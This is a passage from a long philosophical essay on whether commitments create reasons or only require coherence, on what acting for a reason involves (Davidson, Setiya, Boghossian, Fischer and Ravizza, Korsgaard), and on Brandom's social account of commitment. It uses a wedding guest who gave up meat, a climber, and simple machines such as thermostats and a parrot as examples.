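Others accept the bootstrapped reason. On this reply, as the encyclopedia describes it, a man who intends to kill his rival does have a reason to take the means, but it sounds odd to mention it because other reasons greatly outweigh it. The reply explains our reluctance to say that the nephew has a reason. It is less convincing about small decisions. If I decide for no reason to count the bathroom tiles, little may outweigh a reason to start counting, but it would still be strange if my decision had given me one.

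Millar's definitions have the wide form, since avoiding "E without M" means seeing to it that if E, then M. But he still thinks that intentions provide reasons of a kind. If I feel like a walk on a sunny afternoon and intend to take one, he says, my intention in some sense gives me a reason to go, because it gives going a point. He adds that this reason favours the walk without justifying it, and that a walk doesn't need justifying. The same reasoning seems to give the nephew a reason to buy arsenic, in the thin sense that buying it would serve his plan. Noordhof objects to the idea of normative reasons that don't justify. He seems to have a point if a normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act. The fact that arsenic would help to kill the uncle shows how buying it fits the nephew's plan, but does not obviously count in favour of buying it.

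### Can the will create reasons?

The philosopher Ruth Chang agrees that merely intending to do something doesn't give you a reason to do it, but she thinks commitments can create reasons. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) asks the reader to imagine Harry, who is in hospital, heavily sedated, with a full bedpan and no nurse in sight. Emptying the bedpan may strike you as the nurses' job if you and Harry have only been seeing each other casually, but as something you have a special reason to do if you have committed yourself to him. She asks how your commitment could make this difference.

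Chang holds that when you commit yourself to Harry, you *will* his interests to be reasons for you, and your willing makes them reasons. She compares this to stipulating that "glig" means "clearly written, interesting, and insightful", which makes the word mean that for you. Such a commitment differs from a promise because you can make it alone and without telling Harry. Chang also distinguishes it from an intention to *treat* his needs as reasons, which Bratman calls a self-governing policy. She argues that if his needs are not already special reasons for you, treating them as such is a pretence, and a clear-headed person wouldn't do it. If they already are, the policy can't explain why.

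She limits this power in two ways. First, you can create a new reason only when your "given" reasons, which don't depend on anyone's will, "run out". Most reasons are given, such as the reason not to cause needless suffering. They run out when they neither settle which of two options is better nor make the options exactly equal, or when they favour one option by an indeterminate amount. Second, when your given reasons favour one option, a reason you create can never give you most reason to choose the other. Suppose you are a cancer researcher close to a breakthrough, and giving Harry a kidney would ruin your work. If your given reasons favour keeping the kidney, willing his need to be a reason may narrow the gap, but you will still have most reason to keep it.

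These limits are Chang's reply to an old objection. The philosopher Jerry Cohen asked what stops a Mafioso from simply willing himself into having most reason, all things considered, to shoot off his rival's kneecaps. Chang thinks he can give himself more reason to shoot than he had before, but never most reason. The nephew is in the same position. If it is indeterminate how far the reasons against murder outweigh any reasons for it, he can add something to the case for poisoning his uncle. Chang accepts this consequence, but it won't satisfy anyone who rejected bootstrapping because they think decisions should add nothing to the case for murder.

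It is also unclear why willing can give you a reason when intending cannot. Chang says that intending could do so only if some general principle made it a source of reasons, and that no plausible principle does, whereas willing needs no principle because it is itself the source of the reason. She leaves "willing" undefined, so her explanation depends heavily on the comparison with "glig". But a word can mean whatever its user stipulates because nothing else determines whether a private meaning is correct. It seems more possible to be wrong about whether Harry's illness counts in favour of giving him a kidney.

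Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, grants for the sake of argument that the will can create reasons, but objects that Chang's account leaves no way to fail to keep a commitment. If a commitment is an act of will that a person can end by another act of will, then deciding not to do what she was committed to seems to end it. On that view, the woman at the wedding stopped being committed when she chose the lamb, so she had nothing to regret in the morning.

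Chang has a partial answer in the case of the researcher, who can decide to keep her kidney while still willing Harry's need to be a reason. So someone can decide against a commitment without ending it. But the researcher isn't failing, because she does what she has most reason to do. Chang still has to explain how someone could continue to will something to be a reason while ignoring it to eat some lamb.

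Schaab's solution is that committing oneself involves holding oneself accountable, much as one person can hold another accountable. In an example he adapts from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, Arnold is standing on Bella's foot. Bella letting him stay there differs from Arnold ignoring her demand that he move. The woman at the wedding ignored the demand she had made on herself, and never withdrew it. Her guilt the next morning fits this description well. Schaab concludes that commitments create obligations to oneself, which other considerations can outweigh, but that a person is still open to criticism when she doesn't fulfil them. He also thinks that the standing to make such demands depends on respecting the same standing in others, so there are some immoral acts that a commitment can never support.

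### Commitments and obligations

A commitment may create an obligation without being one. Kazemi argues in *Propositional Attitudes as Commitments* that philosophers have often conflated commitments with obligations, and gives several reasons for distinguishing them.

Commitments differ from obligations in the direction of explanation. I ought to meet my friend because I promised to, but it isn't true that I promised to because I ought to. They also differ because we can define obligation, but not commitment, in terms of permission. I am obliged to do something if I am not permitted not to do it. But a passer-by might not be permitted to walk away from a drowning child even though she never committed herself to rescuing anyone. Recognising an obligation isn't enough for commitment either. A smoker can accept that she ought to stop without having committed herself to stopping. Kazemi thinks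 that she would have to bind herself, and so create a demand that was not there before.

Kazemi needs the distinction to answer Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen and Nick Zangwill, who deny that beliefs and intentions are normative by nature. They argue that if beliefs were normative, "Tom believes that it will rain" would be a normative judgement and would behave like one. As Kazemi presents their case, this judgement fails two tests for being normative.

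According to what Zangwill calls the Because Constraint, anyone who says that a car is good must be ready to name some non-normative feature that makes it good, such as its speed or price. If someone said that the car was just good, and that nothing made it so, we would wonder whether they understood the word "good". But someone can say that Tom believes it will rain without being ready to name anything that makes this true of him. His umbrella may be evidence of the belief, but it doesn't make it true that he has it.

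The other test is supervenience, the principle that there can be no normative difference without a non-normative one. If two cars are alike in every non-normative respect, it is incoherent to call only one of them good. Perhaps two people with identical brains and surroundings must have the same beliefs, but it isn't incoherent to deny this. Millions of people think the mind can survive the death of the body, and they may be mistaken without being confused about the word "mind".

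Steglich-Petersen and Zangwill conclude that judgements about what people believe are not normative. Zangwill adds that a person's beliefs explain what she ought to infer, and never the other way round, so a belief can't consist in the "ought". Kazemi accepts these observations but rejects the conclusion, because he says judgements about commitments have the same features and are plainly normative. A person's commitments explain what she ought to do, and he thinks that when we say Tom has promised to come, we need no further non-normative fact in virtue of which the promise exists. So these features don't show that a judgement is non-normative, and beliefs may be normative provided that they are commitments rather than bundles of obligations.

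The obvious objection is that something does make a promise binding, such as Tom's having signed a form. Kazemi replies that "signing" already describes the act as a commitment, and that if we describe it merely as putting ink on paper, it no longer explains why Tom is bound. Kazemi is right about the ink alone, but an opponent can add facts about what people in Tom's society do with forms and how they treat those who don't keep to them. It is less clear that these facts, together with the ink, leave the promise unexplained.

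Kazemi's answer on supervenience is weaker. He says that you might have made a promise in one situation and not in another, although the two were alike in every non-normative respect. Suppose they shared every sound, gesture and brain event. If it still seems possible that you promised in only one, this is probably because we imagine that you meant your words in only one. But then the example relies on the idea that minds could differ while everything physical stays the same, which Zangwill and Steglich-Petersen had already said about beliefs. So it doesn't give him an independent example of a normative judgement that escapes the test.

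His account also has trouble with how beliefs begin. If a commitment requires me to bind myself, it is odd that I can acquire one by opening my eyes and seeing that it is raining. Kazemi responds that I am responsible for holding the belief, not for forming it. I must follow up its consequences, and defend it or drop it when someone challenges it. That seems a fair description of believing, but it involves little self-binding.

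Kazemi claims only that a person can understand what a commitment is without accepting that it depends on non-normative facts. Even if he is right on every point, commitments may still depend on such facts, including causal ones, just as water was H₂O long before anyone who understood the word "water" had reason to think so.

### Being a reason, giving a reason and requiring coherence

The puzzle about causal systems began from the claim that a commitment is a relation to reasons. This could mean that a commitment is itself a reason, so that the woman's having given up meat counts in favour of refusing the lamb. The bootstrapping problem threatens this reading, which also fits her badly. If another guest asked why she wasn't eating the lamb, she would talk about the animal, not just her earlier decision.

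It could also mean that a commitment *gives* her reasons, by making something else count for her that would otherwise have counted less or not at all. This is Chang's view, and it suits love and careers better than vegetarianism. If killing animals for food is wrong, that was a reason to refuse lamb before the woman thought about it, so her commitment is a response to the reason and didn't create it.

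The remaining possibility is that a commitment requires coherence. She ought not to both keep her commitment and go on eating lamb, whether or not she has good reason to be a vegetarian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* distinguishes coherent attitudes from attitudes supported by reasons. Someone who believes in astrology may have perfectly coherent beliefs but no good evidence for them. The nephew who buys his arsenic is coherent too. Some philosophers, including Niko Kolodny, doubt that anyone has a reason to be coherent as such. If they are right, a person can know what coherence requires and still ask why she should care about it.

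Coherence is the safest of the three readings because under it nobody can create a reason by deciding. But it also makes a commitment a relation among a person's own attitudes and acts, which is less than the puzzle seemed to suggest and perhaps less than a commitment needs. A spelling checker removes inconsistencies from a document, but nobody thinks it is committed to anything. The woman, by contrast, asks about the menu before the next wedding because she sees that eating the lamb conflicted with what she thinks is right.

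## What it takes to respond to a reason as a reason

At the next wedding, the woman who gave up meat and a man who has always hated the taste both turn down the lamb. She refuses because her norm requires it, while he only conforms to that norm. Philosophers have mostly studied this difference by asking how acting for a reason differs from merely doing something one has a reason to do.

### Reasons as causes

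Before 1963, many philosophers were convinced that a person's reasons could not cause her actions. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the dispute, mainly credits Davidson with overturning this consensus. As Davidson (2001) explains in *Essays on Actions and Events*, which opens with his 1963 paper, a person who acts for a reason has an attitude in favour of acts of some kind and believes that her act is of that kind. The woman favours refusing meat and believes that turning down the lamb is a case of it.

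Suppose she also dislikes the host and thinks sending back the plate will snub him. She has two reasons to refuse the lamb, and she refuses it. But perhaps she only wanted to snub him, and her principles played no part. Then she had a moral reason to refuse but did not refuse for that reason. Davidson thought a causal link was missing. On his view, a reason explains an act only if having the reason causes the act.

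Davidson's opponents held that a reason explains an act by placing it in a wider pattern. A. I. Melden used the example of a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. We understand the movement once we know about the turn, the rule that drivers must signal, and the practice of signaling by raising an arm. Davidson replied that all of this could be true without explaining why the driver raised his arm, since he might have been waving to a friend.

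Davidson argued that reasons are causes because he thought no other view promised to account for the connection between reasons and acts. His view also makes sense of our mistakes about our own reasons. In one of his examples, someone poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be wrong about which motive led to the poisoning. If reasons are causes, this is a mistake about what caused the act, and such mistakes are easy to make.

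Davidson calls the attitude and the belief themselves the reason. Glock contrasts this with the view that reasons are what people believe or desire, such as the fact that someone killed the lamb. We can restate Davidson's point to suit either view. The philosopher Kieran Setiya, for example, holds that anyone who acts because of a fact must also act because she believes it. The killing can then be the woman's reason, provided her belief that it happened helps cause her refusal.

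### The climber

However, it is not enough for a reason to cause the act. In a 1973 paper, Davidson describes a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows he could do this by loosening his hold. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. He had a reason to let go, and it caused him to let go, but he never chose to and did not do it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

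The same could happen to the woman. Thinking about the slaughter makes her hands shake, and she drops her plate. She doesn't eat the lamb, and her belief that someone killed it explains why, but she hasn't refused it.

Some deviant chains are easier to deal with. In an example Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his intended victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong proposed that an intended result must come about roughly as the agent reasoned that it would. This rules out the gunman's case, because he didn't foresee the stampede. It doesn't rule out the climber's, because loosening his hold relieves him of the weight just as he knew it would. The deviance in his case occurs earlier, between his state of mind and the movement of his hand.

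Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an act to be the reasons for it, but he still believed that they must cause it. These positions are compatible. In the same way, a photograph shows a particular person only if light from her helped to produce it, although nobody could list all the ways light from a person can affect a film without making a picture of her. But anyone who hopes to explain commitments in causal terms has to say more than Davidson did, because they need to pick out the right causal routes without relying on the idea of acting for a reason.

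### Guidance

Setiya tries to do this in *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), and Browne's *Acting for a Reason* (2018) examines his attempt in detail. Setiya proposes that when someone acts intentionally, her desire causes her behaviour and continues to guide it towards what she desires. The climber's desire causes a nervous reaction but doesn't guide what happens next. Setiya describes guidance as a kind of "sustained causation", which he thinks is also present in purposive behaviour that isn't intentional. If he is right, he can use it to explain acting for a reason without circularity.

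Browne answers by changing the example so that the climber dwells on the thought of letting go. He is upset to find himself dwelling on it and starts to tremble, and his hold gradually loosens. The thought now operates throughout the loosening, but he still doesn't let go for a reason.

A defender of guidance could add that guidance involves correction. A man who lets go of a rope on purpose will shake it free if it catches on his glove, but a man who lets go because he is trembling will not. But a thermostat also corrects the temperature of a room, so acting for a reason must require more than correction.

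Setiya also suggests that the act must come from a settled disposition, so that it is not a fluke. Browne replies that some climbers might reliably get nervous and lose their grip whenever they have such thoughts. In later work, Setiya adds that the cause must be "proportional" to its effect. Roughly, this means that it must not include details that make no difference. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a red square. The redness is the proportional cause, because the pigeon would have pecked at a red circle too. Similarly, the general thought of hurting somebody may be what unnerves the climber, regardless of the details about ropes and weight. His specific belief about the rope would then not be the proportional cause of his letting go.

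But the details could matter. Browne imagines that the climber once had an accident on this rock face, with this partner and this equipment, and that only the thought of loosening this rope unnerves him. The thought is then proportional to its effect, but the chain is still deviant. Browne thinks we must already know what a belief might give someone reason to do before we can judge what would be proportional to it in the relevant sense. If so, the repair relies on the idea it was supposed to explain.

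Browne's objections work against each version of guidance that Setiya offers, though they don't prove that no version could succeed. His own approach, which he takes from Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Anscombe, is to give up looking for a general account. He would answer "What is it to act for a reason?" by describing examples, such as following a sign or reading aloud. This may be good advice about humans, but it is less helpful with the dog, because people disagree about whether her behaviour is enough like the examples.

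### Taking something to be a reason

Browne imagines a woman who comes to a crossroads, sees a sign pointing left, and turns left without thinking about it. A man who has never heard of signposts comes to the same crossroads. He sees a plank with a tapered end, and somehow the sight of it makes him decide to turn left. The sign causes both of them to turn, but only the woman follows it. A natural explanation is that she *takes* the sign to be a reason to turn left and he does not.

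Boghossian makes a similar claim about inference in *What Is Inference?* (2014). His "taking condition" is that a person who infers a conclusion must take her premises to support it and draw the conclusion because of that. He describes a habitually depressed man whose thought that he is having a lot of fun causes him to think that there is a lot of suffering in the world. The man has not inferred anything, because he doesn't take his having fun to be evidence of suffering. The case resembles the climber's, except that the effect is also a thought.

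Setiya includes a taking condition for action, on which someone who takes a consideration as her reason has a belief that is partly about itself. She believes that she is hereby acting because she believes the consideration. Browne objects that self-deceived people can have this belief too. A man might apply for a position of authority because he enjoys telling people what to do, while telling himself that he is applying because he has the most experience. If he couldn't tell himself this, he would not apply. His belief about his motive helps to cause his application, but it is false. The example is not decisive, because we could say that his experience is one of his reasons, since he wouldn't apply if he couldn't cite it. But it suggests that thinking of something as one's reason is not the same as acting on it.

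### Achilles and the tortoise

It is tempting to say that taking premises to support a conclusion just means judging that they do. Lewis Carroll showed what is wrong with this in a short dialogue of 1895, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. We can adapt his argument to the lamb:

- A: It is wrong to eat any animal that people have killed for food.
- B: People have killed this lamb for food.
- Z: It is wrong to eat this lamb.

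The tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to make him accept it. Achilles gets him to accept a further claim:

- C: If A and B are true, then Z is true.

The tortoise writes C down with the other premises, but he still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. The tortoise is happy to write that down too:

- D: If A, B and C are true, then Z is true.

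They can go on like this forever. The list of premises grows, and the tortoise never reaches Z.

Suppose the woman can infer Z from A and B only if she first judges that A and B support Z. That judgement is more or less C. If she then has to reason from A, B and C to Z, that inference requires another judgement, which is more or less D. If every inference requires a further judgement that it is justified, she will never infer anything.

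Boghossian's condition requires a thinker to draw her conclusion *because* she takes the premises to support it. A judgement of support that only accompanies the inference, and that she doesn't reason from, would avoid the regress but fail this condition, because it would contribute nothing to her drawing the conclusion.

Esterhazy (2013) gives a better reply in the dissertation *Reasons for Action*. Accepting the statement that A and B imply Z is different from treating the inference as good in practice. The tortoise accepts as many such statements as Achilles likes, but he never moves from the premises to the conclusion. Esterhazy thinks Achilles should have rejected these terms and appealed to a shared practice of accepting certain steps as good without adding a premise for each. Somebody can still question one of those steps, and we can try to defend it, but we can't turn every step into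 a premise.

The reply draws on the English philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who attacked what he called the "intellectualist legend", the idea that whenever people act intelligently they must first consider some proposition about what to do. A good cook can follow rules without reciting them to himself, and he might not even be able to put them into words. Your friend at the crossroads follows the sign in this way, and the woman may likewise refuse the lamb without saying anything to herself about animals.

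Boghossian was also worried about a regress. He suggested that inferring is a matter of following a rule, and that we may have to accept rule-following as basic, with no analysis in other terms. This stops the regress, but it leaves us unable to say how following a norm differs from conforming to it, only that it does. Kripke's sceptic would also ask which rule the person is following. The thermostat switches on without using any premise, so treating a step as good must involve more than taking it without further thought. One difference is that if you ask your friend why she turned left, she can point to the sign, and she can admit that she was wrong if it turns out that somebody had twisted it round.

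### Acting differently when the reasons differ

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, two American philosophers, start from what a person would do if her reasons were different. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they ask what control people need over their acts to be morally responsible for them. They look at the "mechanism" that leads to an act, such as ordinary deliberation, and call it *moderately reasons-responsive* if it meets two conditions:

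- Regular receptivity: in a range of possible situations where the same mechanism operates, the person would recognise sufficient reasons to act otherwise. The reasons she recognises must form a pattern that other people can understand, and some of them must be moral.
- Weak reactivity: in at least one possible situation where the same mechanism operates and there is sufficient reason to act otherwise, she would act otherwise for that reason.

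Suppose the woman who ate the lamb at the first wedding has the same hunger, the same wine and her usual way of making up her mind, but other things are different. If the caterers serve veal, she thinks she should refuse it but eats it anyway. If the waiter warns her that the sauce contains nuts, to which she is severely allergic, she sees that she should refuse the dish and does. If the bride's little sister says that the lamb was her pet, the woman puts down her fork in horror. If the "lamb" turns out to be soya, she sees no reason to refuse it.

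What she counts as a reason forms a pattern we can understand, and some of her reasons are moral, so she is regularly receptive. We might have doubted this if she had objected to killing lambs but not calves and could not explain the difference. She is also weakly reactive, and the nuts would be enough to show it. So by Fischer and Ravizza's standard she was responsive to reasons even while she was eating the lamb. They ask for so little reactivity because people who see what they ought to do and don't do it are usually still responsible.

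Responding correctly in one situation may not be enough, though. *Actual Control* (Heering 2020) compares Carmen, who takes heroin out of curiosity about its effects, with Cody, who has an overwhelming desire for it. Cody would take the drug even if he noticed that it seriously endangered his health, but he would leave his drug den if it were on fire. So he responds to a sufficient reason not to take the drug in at least one situation, and we still don't want to say that he has control over taking it. Requiring correct responses in every situation would be too strict, because even Carmen might sometimes give in to a persuasive dealer. Heering initially proposes that a person must respond correctly in a "suitable proportion" of the relevant situations. This seems reasonable, though it is vague.

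Fischer and Ravizza could reply that the fire changes the mechanism, since terror rather than his usual craving now moves Cody. That may be true, but we then need a way to tell when two situations involve the same mechanism. It's not obvious that the woman's fear of nuts and her ordinary deliberation are the same mechanism.

Fischer and Ravizza need to talk about mechanisms because of a type of example invented by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In Heering's version, Frank votes for Donald Trump for his own reasons. Unknown to him, a device in his brain would have made him vote for Trump if he had been about to do anything else. So Frank would have voted for Trump whatever reasons he had, and yet he acts for his reasons. Fischer and Ravizza can set the device aside because it is not the mechanism that in fact leads to his vote.

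Heering concludes that control depends on how a person exercises her capacity to respond to reasons in the actual situation, not on what she would do in others. His point also applies to the woman who sends back the lamb to snub her host. She has the capacity to refuse lamb on principle, and would exercise it at most other dinners, but she doesn't at this one. Reasons-responsiveness describes what she is able to do, not why she did what she did, so it doesn't replace the causal link that Davidson was looking for.

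### Stepping back

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher influenced by Kant, requires more than this. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that human beings can examine their own perceptions and desires and ask whether to act on them. In her view, a person acts for a reason when her impulse survives this scrutiny. Korsgaard calls the capacity to govern oneself in this way "normative self-government". Like McDowell, she thinks other animals lack this capacity, though she doesn't deny that they act. She thinks their instincts determine what they respond to, whereas a person has to decide what to count as a reason.

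Suppose that before she gave up meat, the woman ate beef but felt disgusted by the idea of eating horse. She asked herself whether her disgust was a good reason to refuse horse meat. She decided that it was not, but that the killing of the animal was, and that this reason applied to cows as well. The definition of moderate reasons-responsiveness does not require her to have asked this question. She could have recognised the right reasons in every situation without ever wondering what made them reasons.

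Korsgaard's demand may seem to restart the tortoise's regress. If the woman may act on a ground only after endorsing it, she needs a standard for endorsing it, and she can then ask whether that standard is a good one. Korsgaard answers that people judge their impulses by their "practical identities", the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as being someone's mother or a citizen of some country. We can question these too, but she thinks the questioning ends when we see that we value ourselves as beings who need reasons at all. Many philosophers aren't convinced it has to end there. A simpler reply is that the woman must be *able* to step back but needn't do it every time. Your friend at the crossroads didn't reflect on the sign, but she could have, and she probably would have if it had pointed into a river.

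People probably also don't need to endorse a ground to respond to it as a reason. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery, although he believes he ought to turn Jim in. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck responds to good moral reasons, because Jim's humanity moves him even though he can't see it as a justification. If Huck had thought about it carefully, he might have turned Jim in.

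If Arpaly is right, a person can respond to a reason without having a commitment that reflects it. Huck blames himself for helping Jim, so by Bilgrami's test he is committed to the norm he breaks. The woman at the wedding, by contrast, is committed to the norm that the reason supports, and she blames herself for not acting on it. Her self-criticism depends on seeing the animal's death as a reason she ignored. So Korsgaard's demand may be too strong for responding to reasons but closer to right for having a commitment, provided it concerns what a person is able to do.

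### Infants, animals and machines

A requirement for commitment that only adults could meet might be too strong, and one that a thermostat could meet is certainly too weak to be sufficient. *setiya on intentional action* (2009), a blog post criticising Setiya, treats a cat stalking a bird as acting intentionally because it is pursuing a goal, unlike a cat that pulls its paw back from something sharp by reflex. If that is right, some animals meet the requirements that Davidson and Setiya began with, but meeting them is far from enough to make a cat committed to catching birds.

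The American philosopher David Velleman argues that desiring something can't require judging it to be good, because small children have desires but arguably lack the concept of goodness. Esterhazy takes this objection seriously. It counts against any view that acting for a reason always requires an explicit judgement about what is good, but it has less force against a requirement on commitments, since few people think one-year-olds have commitments.

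In the table, the infant is a child about one year old and the machine is a thermostat. The verdicts follow from the definitions and from how the things in the table ordinarily behave, and several would change if we described that behaviour differently.

| Requirement | Infants | Trained animals | Simple machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A want and a belief cause the act (Davidson) | Apparently, as when a child reaches for a toy | Apparently, as when a dog waits for her owner to leave | Only if a dial setting and a sensor reading count as a want and a belief |
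| The cause goes on guiding the behaviour and correcting it | Yes, though clumsily | Yes | Yes |
| An explicit judgement that the ground supports the act | No | Probably not | No |
| Treating a step as good in practice, without a judgement | Unclear | Disputed: the dog may only have learned what follows what | No, unless switching on is enough |
| Moderate reasons-responsiveness (Fischer and Ravizza) | No, because they do not recognise moral reasons | Probably not, for the same reason, though they react to rewards and threats | No |
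| The ability to ask whether a ground is a good reason (Korsgaard) | Not yet | No, according to Korsgaard and McDowell | No |

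## Whether a commitment needs other people to hold one to it

Nothing so far rules out that a castaway, alone on an island, could have commitments. She could resolve not to eat the island's goats, then eat one and blame herself. Robert Brandom, an American philosopher who has developed many of Sellars's ideas, thinks that commitments depend on other people. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he treats a commitment as a social status, which a person has because of how she and others treat what she does. A debt is such a status, and no scan of a debtor's brain would show how much she owes. Brandom is mainly interested in the commitments people take on by making assertions, and he sees assertions as moves in a practice of giving and asking for reasons.

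### Keeping score

In his lecture handout *Week 4 Notes*, Brandom explains that understanding what someone says involves knowing what she is committing herself to, what would entitle her to it, and which other commitments it rules out. Listeners keep track of this for each speaker, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. Suppose Ruth, Tom and Maya are looking at a roll of cloth in a draper's shop.

1. Ruth says, "The cloth is scarlet." Tom now counts her as committed to its being scarlet, and so to its being red and coloured, whether or not she thinks of these consequences. He also counts her as barred from claiming that it is green. He assumes that she is entitled to her claim, because she can see the cloth and knows her colours. He could repeat it to a customer on her authority.
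2. Maya says, "But the lamp above it is red." This challenges Ruth's entitlement. She is still committed to her claim, but Tom stops treating her as entitled to it.
3. Ruth says, "I looked at it by the door, in daylight." She has taken on a further commitment to defend her claim about the colour. Tom accepts it and treats her as entitled again.
4. Maya remembers that there is a red awning over the door, but she says nothing. Her score now differs from Tom's, because she doesn't think Ruth is entitled to her claim.

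If Ruth then said the cloth was green, Tom and Maya would count her as committed to two incompatible claims. Brandom allows for this, since people do contradict themselves.

His *Handout for Week 13* equates commitments with responsibilities and entitlements with authority. Ruth is responsible for defending her claim, and if she can defend it, others may rely on it. The handout also distinguishes attributing a status to someone else from acknowledging one's own. If Ruth doesn't know that scarlet is a shade of red, she won't acknowledge that she is committed to the cloth being red, but Tom will still attribute that commitment to her. Bilgrami would say the commitment isn't hers until she acknowledges it.

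Some inferences entitle someone to a conclusion without committing her to it. In an example from Laurier's *Making "Reasons" Explicit* (2009), someone entitled to say that a match is dry has some entitlement to say that it will light if struck. But if she is also entitled to say that it is extremely cold, she has some entitlement to say that it won't light. The inference from "scarlet" to "red" is different, because no further information could show that a cloth is scarlet but not red.

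Suppose the draper keeps a parrot that says "red" whenever someone shows it a red thing. It may be more reliable than Ruth, but Brandom denies that it has claimed anything. It doesn't treat anything as following from "red" or as incompatible with it, and if it squawks "green" a moment later, it hasn't contradicted itself. The draper could use the parrot to sort cloth, but she would have to draw the conclusions herself.

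A cleverer parrot might say "coloured" after "red" and shake its head when asked whether the cloth is green. Brandom needs to explain why adding regular responses like these, however many, would not amount to following a norm.

### Rules and regularities

Brandom argues, drawing on Wittgenstein, that some norms must be implicit in what people do before anybody states them as rules. Suppose a draper gives her new assistant a card that says "Put scarlet cloth on the top shelf." He isn't sure what counts as scarlet, so she gives him another card, which says that scarlet is a bright red with a little orange in it. Now he needs to know how much orange, and in what light to look. He could misapply any card she gives him. If applying a rule correctly always required following a further rule, he could never start sorting the cloth.

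An implicit norm can't be just a regularity in behaviour, because whatever someone does fits some regularity, and something has to pick out the one that determines what counts as a mistake. Suppose the assistant puts only scarlet cloth on the top shelf all year, and today he puts a crimson roll there. His behaviour before today fits the regularity "scarlet on the top shelf", but it also fits "scarlet until today, and crimson from today on". He has made a mistake by the first but not by the second. Kripke raised the same problem about adding with his quus example.

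The simplest or most natural regularity may not be the one that matters, because real norms are often not the neatest ones available. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) mentions an 1893 case in which the US Supreme Court decided that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although biologically they fit better among the fruits.

Brandom himself holds that norms depend on attitudes of assessment. The assistant has made a mistake because the draper, or somebody else, treats his action as a mistake, for instance by taking the crimson roll down and telling him off. Iron rusts regularly in damp air, but it doesn't treat any of its rusting as correct or incorrect. In one of Brandom's simplest examples, a community beats anyone who enters a certain hut without showing the right kind of leaf. By doing so, the community treats entering without the leaf as wrong, even if nobody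 has ever stated the rule. The penalty could also be a change in status, such as losing the right to attend a festival.

### Is the account circular?

The draper may be wrong to tell the assistant off, because people can assess well or badly. If "assessing" only means that she tends to scold him in certain circumstances, the problem about regularities returns, since her scolding also fits many regularities. If it means scolding him when he deserves it, the account explains one norm by another. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* calls the opening chapter of Brandom's book, where he sets out these foundations, one of its least satisfactory parts. *Pragmatics, Pittsburgh style* (2008) also examines how far his account avoids circularity.

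Brandom accepts that assessing is normative, and says there are norms "all the way down". He wants to explain what claims mean in terms of norms, but doesn't try to explain norms in terms of anything else. He defends this by comparing norms with modal notions. As Laurier reports, philosophers who wanted a scientific account of the mind used to distrust possibility and necessity but now use them freely, and Brandom thinks they should do the same with norms. Gideon Rosen responded by asking whether we understand norms any better than meaning, which they are supposed to explain. Laurier thinks philosophers have made a lot of progress with necessity in fifty years, and far less with norms.

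Brandom's reply answers the charge of circularity, but it makes his account less useful for the puzzle about causal systems. The account explains how such a system could acquire commitments, by joining a practice in which people assess one another, but not what makes some of the causal processes in that practice assessments.

### Could everyone be wrong?

A whole community can be wrong. For example, everyone in a town might call a white cloth scarlet because they have only seen it under red lamps. So being correct cannot just mean being accepted by the community.

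Brandom replies that correctness doesn't depend on a verdict of the community. There are only individual scorekeepers, and each of them distinguishes what other people are committed to from what she herself takes to be true. Maya can think that everyone else in town is wrong about the cloth, and they can think the same about her. He also offers what he calls "objectivity proofs", which rely on the principle that two claims have the same content only if they are incompatible with the same things. We can adapt the idea to three claims:

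- S: The cloth is scarlet.
- C: Everyone in town is committed to the cloth's being scarlet.
- N: Nobody in town is committed to anything about the cloth.

N is incompatible with C but not with S, so S and C are different claims. The lecture notes generalise this result to the claim that saying how things are is never equivalent to saying who is committed or entitled to what.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas doubted that Brandom's account of objectivity succeeds, and Brandom called this scepticism understandable in *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*. The proof shows that people who talk in this way distinguish truth from agreement, but it doesn't explain what would make a whole community wrong about a norm. Someone can show the town its mistake about the cloth by carrying the cloth into white light. But if everybody came to use "scarlet" for crimson too, and nobody ever objected, it would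 be harder to say what made them wrong and not just speakers of a slightly different language.

The castaway is also a problem for Brandom. His reply about the community requires someone to distinguish what a person takes to be right from what is right, but a person can do this alone by assessing at one time what she took to be right at another. The woman who ate the lamb criticised herself the next morning, and she would have been no less committed if nobody else had ever known. She probably learned to criticise herself from people who criticised her, as a defender of the social view could point out, but this doesn't show that she needs other people to use that ability now. Brandom's arguments therefore make a better case that commitments need assessment than that a second person must do the assessing.

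### Laurier's doubt

Brandom says that commitment and entitlement correspond to obligation and permission, and suggests that being committed to doing something could mean not being entitled not to do it. Laurier argues that this can't be right, because I am permitted to do whatever I am obliged to do, but someone can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it. The definition also fails when commitments conflict. If I am committed both to going to a party and to staying away, it implies that I am entitled to neither, since each commitment rules out entitlement to the other option. But Brandom allows that someone with conflicting commitments may be entitled to one of them.

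Laurier also questions whether commitments are normative at all. A man who has said he will kill his neighbour may be committed to doing it, but he doesn't seem to have a reason to, at least in any ordinary sense. Commitments don't seem to be reasons for beliefs either. If someone infers that the sky isn't blue from the fact that it is red, she takes that fact as her reason, not her commitment to it. "I am committed to the sky's being red, so it isn't blue" is a bad inference.

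On Brandom's account, nobody can be committed to the sky's being red without also being committed to its not being blue. Laurier points out that having the first commitment without the second would be impossible, not irrational. If Bilgrami is right that a norm must be possible to violate, the link between the two commitments is not a norm.

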